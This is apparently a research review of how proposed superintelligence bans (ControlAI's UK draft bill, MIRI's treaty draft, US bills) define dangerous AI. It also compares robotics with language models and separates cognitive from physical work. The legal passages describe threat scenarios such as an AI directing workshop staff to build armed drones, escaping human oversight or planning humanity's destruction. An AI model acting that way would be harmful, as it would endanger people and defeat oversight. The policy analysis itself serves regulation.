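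Section 6 of the draft also covers AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction. The Home Secretary would have to list this "automated AI research and development" too, and section 14 would make intentionally engaging in it a crime. The activities range from generating hypotheses to work on specialised hardware, where the verbs include "fabricate", "package" and "manufacture". An AI running a chip factory on its own authority could therefore be illegal, but an AI that only designed the chips would be just as illegal.

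### When people do the physical work

All four skills carry the word "independently". On a strict reading that would exclude most systems without a body, because somebody has to mix the chemicals or bolt the drone together. Section 5(4) of ControlAI's draft rules that reading out. A system has a capability independently if it can exercise it while any person's involvement is one of the following:

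- nominal or perfunctory
- limited to providing "resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system"
- otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful human direction or control over the steps that matter

Suppose an AI designs an armed drone, orders the parts and tells the staff of a workshop how to assemble them. The staff do all the manual work, but the capability counts as the AI's own because they only carry out its instructions. It would not count as the AI's own if an engineer chose the design, reviewed each stage and used the AI for calculations, because a person would then control the steps that matter.

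As a legal matter, the draft counts tasks that an AI system can get done by instructing people. Whether people carry out an AI's instructions well enough is a factual question that the draft does not settle.

The rule settles that point only for section 5, because it begins "For the purposes of this section". Section 3, which defines what the bill bans, has no similar rule. A developer could argue that an AI which needs a gang of people to defeat the police hasn't done so through "its capabilities", but that is probably the weaker argument. Section 3 doesn't contain the word "independently", and directing a gang is arguably one of the AI's capabilities.

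Sanders and Casar's "plan and execute" and MIRI's "plan and successfully execute" also leave unclear whether a system executes a plan when people or hired machines do the physical steps. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, concerns systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Without a rule like section 5(4), a court would have to decide how much human help is compatible with "autonomously".

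Section 5 has legal consequences in the draft, even though it isn't the ban itself. Section 7 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, and activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill count as facilitating it. A company could therefore commit the offence by deliberately training a model to get better at directing workshops in building weapons, even if the model were far from meeting section 3. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

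Under section 29, the Home Secretary may also order a developer to stop if he or she reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that an order is necessary to deal with the risk. The developer need not have broken any rule. The order can last up to six months and is renewable. Because the definition of each skill includes section 5(4), this power can apply to a system that relies on people for everything physical.

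ControlAI's draft dates from May 2026 and was written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the organisation's page *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by Out-Law News, quotes the definition from the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September, which differs from the May version only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Other clauses could have changed more, since ControlAI published the proposed law again the day before its introduction, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The wording of section 5(4) given above comes from the May draft.

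### Limits on computing in place of tasks

MIRI's draft agreement combines the two kinds of definition in one sentence. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is "sufficiently superhuman" for it to plan humanity's destruction and carry the plan out. The outcome determines how high the performance must be, since "sufficiently" means superhuman enough to do this. The definition doesn't list tasks or set a share of them that an AI must pass.

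The sentence is based on the assumption that cognitive superiority could be enough to destroy humanity. If that also required physical skills that an AI could neither have nor borrow, no AI could meet the definition, however well it could think.

Inspectors would seldom have to apply it. Article II goes on to provide that unauthorised AI development above certain limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence. The limits are amounts of training compute:

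| Operations used in training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No oversight or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s are also monitored. A banned training run on unmonitored hardware would be very slow. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need roughly a week at full speed to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

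None of these numbers depends on what a system can do. The same limits apply to a model that controls robot arms and a model that writes legal briefs if their developers used the same amount of compute. MIRI prefers numbers because they prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. The words "cognitive" and "most" are both open to such disputes. However, compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Better methods can produce a more capable system from the same number of operations, so the draft allows a technical body to change the limits and to keep a list of permitted training methods.

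Physical work comes up once in the rules on training, as grounds for leniency. The technical body may exempt activities it considers safe, and the draft's examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Developers of such systems could use more than 10^24 operations under the body's supervision. Driving is a physical task, so under this draft a physical purpose may make it easier to get permission for a large training run.

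The two US bills also use compute, at higher levels. Stan reports that Sanders and Casar's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and would last until the new department was staffed and had set clear rules. S. 2938 would require testing only above 10^26 operations. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would be illegal under MIRI's draft, paused under the Sanders and Casar bill, and not covered by S. 2938. None of these outcomes would depend on whether the resulting system could do physical tasks.

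### How far the proposals have got

None of the five had the force of law at the start of December 2026. The Statement is a nonbinding appeal. MIRI's agreement is a researchers' draft with no signatories, and the United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, each with a veto.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it, 29 September 2025. Its page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter showed no further action as of June 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill didn't yet have a number when Roll Call reported on it, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

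Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which means an individual MP proposed it rather than the government. Out-Law News notes that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government had declined to back this one, though it was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

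## Why does robotics lag behind language models, and by how much?

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by Arvind Narayanan, quotes this original statement of the paradox along with Moravec's explanation.

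The explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had about a billion years to get better at sensing and moving, so people do both superbly and hardly notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people haven't mastered it yet. On this account, reasoning only seems very hard because humans are beginners at it.

If Moravec was right, machines should master the cognitive part of any task list well before the physical part.

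### Is the paradox true?

Narayanan, a computer scientist, argued in January 2026 that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. His examples cover every combination:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
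| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers discuss tasks like soccer, which people do better, and web search, which machines do better. They rarely discuss tic-tac-toe, which is trivial for both, or undeciphered scripts, which seem hopeless for both. Anyone who looks only at the tasks researchers discuss will conclude that people and machines have opposite strengths.

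The paradox has also been a poor predictor. Computer vision was a standard example of a task easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. Narayanan warns that robotics could see a similar breakthrough, so the paradox gives false comfort. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but it may depend on everything that brains learned before it, in which case there would be no separate skill of abstract thought for a machine to learn easily.

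Defenders of the paradox can answer with a weaker claim. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Narayanan's table doesn't refute this version, because tasks spread evenly over all four cells would show no correlation. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* also distinguishes today's loose usage from what Moravec probably meant, that reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take an enormous amount. That claim is about particular abilities, so tic-tac-toe isn't a counterexample.

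Part of Moravec's statement is out of date, though. He named mobility as well as perception, and robots have become very good at running. Physics World (2026) reports that a humanoid ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 in 50:26, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that summer, another ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds.

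Robots are much worse at using their hands than at walking. The engineering causes explain this gap better than evolution does. Walking is at least as old as grasping, so if a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it is to copy, walking should be just as hard.

### Why handling things is hard for machines

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robots have no comparable supply. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, estimates the difference by converting both kinds of data into time:

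- A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model.
- The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings.

The ratio is 100,000 to 1. The first figure, 100,000 years of reading, is plausible. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would read about 126 million words a year and about 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, roughly the scale of the text that large models train on.

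Goldberg adds that, at the current rate of about a year of data per year, a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years. He uses the figure to illustrate the gap and doesn't expect it to take that long. Most of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the movement of every joint. Eight hours of this work gives eight hours of data, he told UC Berkeley News in an interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). But many people can do it at once. If 30,000 operators each worked eight hours every day, they would record 10,000 years of data annually and close the gap in a decade. It is unclear whether an hour of towel folding teaches a robot as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model. Goldberg expects robots to need more data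 than language models because he thinks training them is more complex.

Video is an obvious alternative. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking or folding clothes, but Goldberg says that researchers can't reliably recover exact finger movements from flat pictures. Some developers have still made progress with video. The DeepCybo Team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model that learned about physical interaction entirely from videos of people before its developers added robot recordings and simulations. It averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Those tests don't measure movement, for which the team offers examples but no comparable score.

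Robots already at work can collect data too. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but nearly all of it concerns packages.

Data on touch is even scarcer, because cameras don't record it. A person putting a key into a lock can feel when it catches, while many robots have to judge by sight. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how volunteers in Daniela Rus's laboratory chop vegetables and pour liquids while wearing sensors that record fingertip pressure, movement and gaze. Her colleague Russ Tedrake says that applying large language models directly to robots isn't enough, and that robots need sensors for force and touch.

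Simulation could supply unlimited practice, and it works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic roughness, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. Dancing avoids most of these problems because "the floor doesn't do anything," as one robotics executive told Understanding AI.

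Scores in simulation can therefore be misleading. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) reports that its model averaged a 93.5% success rate on 50 two-armed tasks in simulation and solved 15 of them every time. Physical Intelligence, a leading robotics startup, averaged about 52% on a set of real household chores. The tasks differed, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure the gap between simulation and the real world.

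Trials on real robots are slow, and adding processors doesn't speed them up. Physical Intelligence took about eight hours to record 176 successful examples for teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out. When the Toyota Research Institute compared training methods, it ran 47,000 trials in simulation and only 1,800 on real robots.

Mistakes also cost more. A program that breaks can go back to its last working version, but a burnt omelette stays burnt. Long jobs suffer most, as a simple calculation shows. If a robot can't recover from errors and each step succeeds independently with probability r, a job of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. For 20 steps:

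| Success per step | Success for the whole job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Some robots do recover from small errors, such as a misaligned earphone, so the table is too pessimistic for them.

Hardware also holds robotics back. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down. Agility Robotics found that some of its robots fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. Prices range from $13,500 for a G1 to about $130,000 for a humanoid from the company Figure, and the purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of putting a robot to work. A company can copy a language model almost for free, but it has to build and repair each robot separately.

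### From camera images to movement

Most leading robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and words, such as "clean the kitchen", and produces movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

1. **Seeing.** Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and a few earlier frames. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints. It gets no information about touch.
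2. **Choosing a step.** A planning model picks the next small task, such as "open the fridge door". A person can do this instead by talking the robot through the job.
3. **Picturing the result.** An image generator draws what the cameras should see shortly afterwards if the step goes well. The picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the words leave out. The generator makes a new one when the step changes or after four seconds.
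4. **Setting the standard.** The prompt asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Such labels are useful because Ai and colleagues also trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts, marked as such.
5. **Planning the movement.** The largest part of the model, which began as a general vision-language model, processes all this. A smaller network then turns random numbers into the next 50 movement commands, in five rounds of refinement.
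6. **Moving.** The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the commands and then switches to a new set. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so each plan covers one second and the robot uses at most half of it.

The last two steps leave little time for computation. Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, while a language model can spend minutes on a hard question. Wang and Sun note that the need for quick reactions often limits how large a robot's model can be.

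### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI in February. They relied partly on developers' videos and claims, but they looked for signs of editing and remote control, and they didn't assume that a robot could do in a new place what it did in a demonstration. These are eight of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects:

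| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, near human speed |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
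| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits | Robots do parts of the job, never all of it |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Serious limits | Robots have managed only ports that are easy to reach |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | A few single dishes, with no learning of new recipes |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. They think speed matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind if the laundry takes an hour while they're out.

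Performance can differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a 2025 predecessor of π0.7, on tasks whose names match those in RLBench, a simulated benchmark. On familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting a shape into a shape sorter. On unfamiliar tasks, it averaged about 24%, and it could close a microwave but not a laptop.

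π0.7 does better, at least in its developer's tests. Ai and colleagues took it to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data and gave it three to six instructions in a row. It clearly outperformed both π0.5 and the model in between. It also folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms that had never been used for laundry in training, and did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with those arms. For a new appliance, an air fryer, a person first had to coach it step by step.

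*Position* (2026), a paper on testing robot models, argues that even a good success rate can't by itself show whether a robot succeeds because it has grasped how objects behave or because the test resembles its training. The paper proposes varying the wording and the physics of a task separately.

Few developers publish the time between their robots' failures, but it can be estimated from other figures. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, which is about five failures, or one every five hours. Goldberg says that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour. A warehouse robot that picked 360 items an hour with 99.9% reliability would fail about once every three hours. These are repetitive jobs in settings arranged to suit the robot, so a home robot would probably fail more often.

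Robots have the same limits in factories and shops. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a robot from Galbot took about 40 seconds to fetch each box when Understanding AI's reporter visited in May 2026, though the company said newer installations were twice as fast. The robot needed about five minutes of training for each new product. The battery maker CATL, however, claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability.

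### Operators behind the demonstrations

Some impressive robots have relied on human operators. Understanding AI concludes that people were controlling the Tesla Optimus robots that served drinks at a party in 2024. More recently, 1X showed its Neo robot watering plants, apparently under human control. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

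Customers may pay for remote labour directly. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* (Xue, 2025) describes a business in which a household hires someone elsewhere to steer or supervise its robot. Companies have promised to put robots in homes by the end of 2026, and Understanding AI expects some of them to rely heavily on operators. No source gives the share of demonstrations that rely on operators, so a video of a robot doing chores is weak evidence that it can do them alone, unless its maker says that the robot acted alone and shows uncut footage.

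### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. About 16,000 were installed in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The firm counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

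Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a higher count from another industry group. The groups may disagree about what counts as a humanoid or as a shipment, but all of them put China far ahead.

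Only 13% of these robots went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing in the first half of the year, about 4,000 machines in total, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and another 19% greeted or served the public. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

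Humanoids are also a poor guide to how much physical work machines do. Amazon has over a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy, and mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks. Waymo, the self-driving car company, carries passengers in 11 cities. Navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much.

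### The distance from language models

Language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while robots still can't assemble a dressing table. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

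Task length gives a rough measure of the gap. In the summer of 2026 the startup Skild AI said that its latest model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. An eight-hour working day is 48 times as long. (DYNA's robot ran for 24 hours, but it repeated a job that takes a couple of minutes.) This comparison doesn't account for reliability or the difficulty of the tasks, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

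Rivière and Denain's review also gives a rough value for f, the share of physical domains in which a system meets the bar. Two of their 14 tasks (about 14%), warehouse picking and underwater inspection, had reached full commercial use. If physical tasks made up 30% of a list and a system were perfect at everything else, its score would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 74%, well short of a 95% threshold. The 14 tasks aren't a representative sample of physical work, and commercial use isn't the same as matching people, but f would have to be far higher for the system to pass.

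Whether the gap is narrowing depends on the skill. Robots have caught up in running, and they are improving fast in manipulation, though from a low base. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges that an eight-year-old could mostly do, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence completed ten of them within three and a half months, but its robots had the 52% success rate mentioned above and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, including hammering a nail and making a bed. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution.

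Learning from one demonstration, which the startup Generalist also announced in August, would be a real advance if it works outside the companies' own tests, because it would reduce the need for hundreds of recordings per task. But language models have advanced at least as far in the same period, so there is little sign that robots are catching up in general. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki predicted that robotic manipulation could reach human speed and 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. Published results so far fall well short of both.

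### Software or hardware?

Roboticists disagree about what is holding robots back. One test is to have a person operate the robot. If the person can do the job through the robot's arms and cameras, the hardware is good enough and the software is the limitation. By this test, the Optimus robots of 2024 had adequate hardware for tending a bar. Robot hardware is probably also adequate for most of the tasks in the table above, since developers train robots on recordings of people doing those tasks by remote control.

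Those who blame software also disagree about how to fix it. In a 2025 debate that MIT CSAIL summarised, Rus and Tedrake argued that robots need far more data, because physical models fail outside controlled settings. Tedrake's robots learned to recover from errors while slicing apples, though no one had programmed them to. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without explicit models may work for a while and then suddenly fail, and Aude Billard warned that adding data without structure makes robots brittle. Goldberg wants to use conventional engineering first to get robots into paid work, where they can collect the data. He has a stake in this approach through Ambi, but its machines do work in real warehouses.

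One reason to think hardware holds robotics back is that there are some jobs no operator could do well through today's robots. A G1 can't carry boxes all day, whoever operates it, if it has to stop every 15 minutes to cool down. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm would run into hard limits, partly because robot hands are often surprisingly weak. In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify another limit, which is that robots' onboard computers can't yet run the new models fast enough within their power and heat constraints.

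Both sides are probably right about different jobs. Software seems to be the main obstacle to folding laundry or clearing a table, since robots can already do these jobs when a person controls them. Hardware matters more for heavy work, long shifts and work near people, where a legged robot can fall on someone if its motors stop. A system that was superhuman at cognitive work could presumably improve robot software quickly, so robots might be able to fold laundry soon after such a system arrived, but stronger hands and cooler motors would still have to be designed, tested and manufactured.

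## Where does cognitive work end and physical work begin?

Leaving physical tasks out of a threshold only works if people can tell which tasks are physical. Proving a theorem and laying bricks are easy to classify, but many jobs mix thinking with handling things. Whether a threshold covers these jobs often depends on whether it is defined in terms of "cognitive", "remote" or "computer-based" work.

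### Six hard cases

| Task | Cognitive? | Remote? | Computer-based? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Partly | Only through a surgical robot | Only through a surgical robot |
| Driving | Largely | No | No |
| Laboratory science | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Nursing | Partly | A small part | A larger part |
| Piloting a drone from a desk | Depends on the autopilot | Yes | Yes |
| Writing software that controls a robot | Yes | Yes, apart from trials | Yes, apart from trials |

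A surgeon has to decide what to cut and then cut it precisely. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by steering a robot over a fibre-optic link. They worked remotely through a computer, but they needed the same judgement as usual and much the same control of their hands. New equipment can therefore make a task remote without making it more cognitive.

Driving is hard to classify. Turning a wheel takes little skill, and most of the difficulty lies in seeing what is happening and guessing what other people will do, which makes driving largely cognitive. But nobody can finish the task without moving a car, and labour studies treat it as physical. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) counts an occupation as impossible to do at home if operating vehicles or similar equipment is very important to it. Anthropic's *What work can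 robots do?* (2026) puts driving among the jobs that today's robots are best able to do.

A laboratory scientist's tasks are easier to separate. Analysing results is cognitive work that the scientist can do from another city, while feeding cells is physical. Classifying the whole job is harder. Using survey data, Dingel and Neiman estimated that 54% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences can be done at home. When they classified occupations by their own judgement instead, they got 36%.

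The sources disagree most about nursing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work, classifies registered nursing as "predominantly digital" because at least 60% of its tasks are digital when weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Yet by Dingel and Neiman's method, only 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs could be done from home, and Anthropic found that robots can do little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled surroundings. All three findings could be right, because a nurse may have more digital tasks than physical ones and still need to be on the ward, often to type notes about a patient they have just examined. Comforting a frightened patient is harder to classify, since the difficulty lies in communicating but being in the room may help.

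Piloting a drone from a desk is clearly remote and computer-based. Steering it through a window takes fine control of movement, but a pilot who only sets a route and decides where to look is doing cognitive work. The aircraft moves in both cases, and a threshold limited to "remote" tasks includes both, as it includes the remote crane operator's job.

Writing the software that controls a robot is cognitive work, even though the software is for physical tasks. If an AI writes a program that lets a robot load a dishwasher, only writing the program counts towards a cognitive threshold. A definition that leaves out physical tasks therefore still includes writing software that lets machines do them.

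### How much work is remote?

Dingel and Neiman used surveys of US workers in nearly 1,000 occupations to estimate how many jobs people could do entirely from home. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as workers spending most of their time walking or using email less than once a month. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages, assuming everyone works the same hours.

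The 37% is an upper bound, because the conditions ignore many things that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. The estimate also classifies 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Without teachers, it would be about 31%.

A job that people can't do at home isn't necessarily physical. Among occupations ruled out of home working by a single condition, the most common reason was that dealing directly with the public was very important. Some of that work, such as advising customers in a bank, is cognitive even though it happens in person.

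Later estimates count tasks instead of whole jobs. A Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), says Anthropic analysed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and found that physical tasks took up 46% of US working time, leaving 54% for non-physical tasks. The two studies are consistent if people in the 63% of jobs that can't be done at home spend about 27% of their time on non-physical tasks (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.27 ≈ 0.54), assuming equal hours in every job and no physical tasks in jobs that can be done at home.

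Whether a threshold counts jobs or tasks therefore determines whether a disembodied system can meet it:

- **"Most jobs".** The system can do at most 37% of US jobs from start to finish, so it fails however clever it is. It also fails if each job counts in proportion to its wages, because 46% is still less than half.
- **"Most tasks".** If tasks count by working time, the ceiling of 1 − p is 54%. The system can pass, but only if it meets the bar in about 93% of the non-physical work (50 ÷ 54).

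In the second case, some of the 54% must happen in person, and if that part exceeds four percentage points, a disembodied system can't reach half. Weighting tasks by pay, as OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" might suggest, would probably raise the maximum share such a system could do, since jobs that people can do from home tend to pay more.

The share of jobs that people could do from home also varies by country. Dingel and Neiman estimate that it is more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. A treaty with a threshold of "most jobs" would have to specify which countries' jobs it counts.

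Figures for occupational groups also differ greatly depending on whether one counts jobs or tasks. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* estimates the share of tasks that language models could in theory perform, and Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) lists the results for many groups. The table compares some of these results with Dingel and Neiman's figures.

| Occupational group | Jobs people could do at home | Tasks language models could in theory do |
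|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 94% |
| Law | 97% | 89% |
| Education and libraries | 98% | 62% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 85% |
| Life, physical and social sciences | 54% | 77% |
| Sales | 28% | 62% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5% | 60% |

In health care, a language model could in theory do most of the tasks but almost none of the jobs. By contrast, nearly all teachers could work through a screen, but more than a third of their tasks are beyond a language model even in theory.

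Robots would raise these ceilings. Anthropic estimates that they can already do about three-quarters of physical work, or 34% of all working time. This count is generous because it includes tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. Rivière and Denain found robots in full commercial use for only two of 14 tasks, and Anthropic finds them cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. Even on the generous count, a system that combined all those robots with perfect performance on non-physical work would cover 88% of working time (54 + 34) and miss a 95% threshold.

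### Tests of computer-based work

GDPval is one of two benchmarks that measure how much computer-based work AI can do. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI picked the digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and results in a document, spreadsheet, design or similar product.

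Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's output with a professional's without being told which is which. In October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time on a sample of 220 tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since. The grading is partly subjective, since two human experts agree only 71% of the time.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly bought finished projects from freelancers instead. Their 240 projects include architecture, video, product design and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Three evaluators look at each AI version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, also in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead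 of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because it costs more to run.)

Both benchmarks consist entirely of work done at a computer, yet in October 2025 the best score on one was about 19 times the best score on the other. The mix of tasks is a more likely explanation than the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that AI does no worse on projects that take people longer. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most writing work because AI could already do much of it, and their projects depend heavily on images, sound and 3D models. A threshold restricted to "computer-based tasks" could therefore be easy or very hard to meet, depending on which tasks it includes.

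GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out all manual work and a good deal of remote work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, which people have but rarely write down. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork, contact with clients and anything whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole digital professions.

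Some tasks come with files that took physical work to produce. One Remote Labor Index project asks for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and supplies photographs and measurements that someone had already visited the site to take. An AI that did the project perfectly would show that it could do the architect's desk work, but not that it could do the site visit the desk work depended on.

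### Does some thinking require a body?

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that a mind needs a body to understand certain things. If they are right, a system without a body could fail at tasks that look purely cognitive.

In a 1990 argument about meaning, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad concluded that at least some words must be connected to things the learner can perceive.

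Another argument comes from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put kittens in a carousel in pairs. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked learned to guide their movements by sight in the normal way, for example by avoiding a steep drop.

Understanding concepts that involve movement may also require some physical ability. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) proposes a test that doesn't assess motor skills. It assumes that suitable questions can test whether a system understands motor concepts, but allows that a system may need some motor ability to understand them. In that case, a written question about tying a shoelace with one hand would indirectly test whether the system has a body. Morris and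 colleagues similarly allow that a system may need a body to gain the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, though they also suggest that a body may be only one way to get it.

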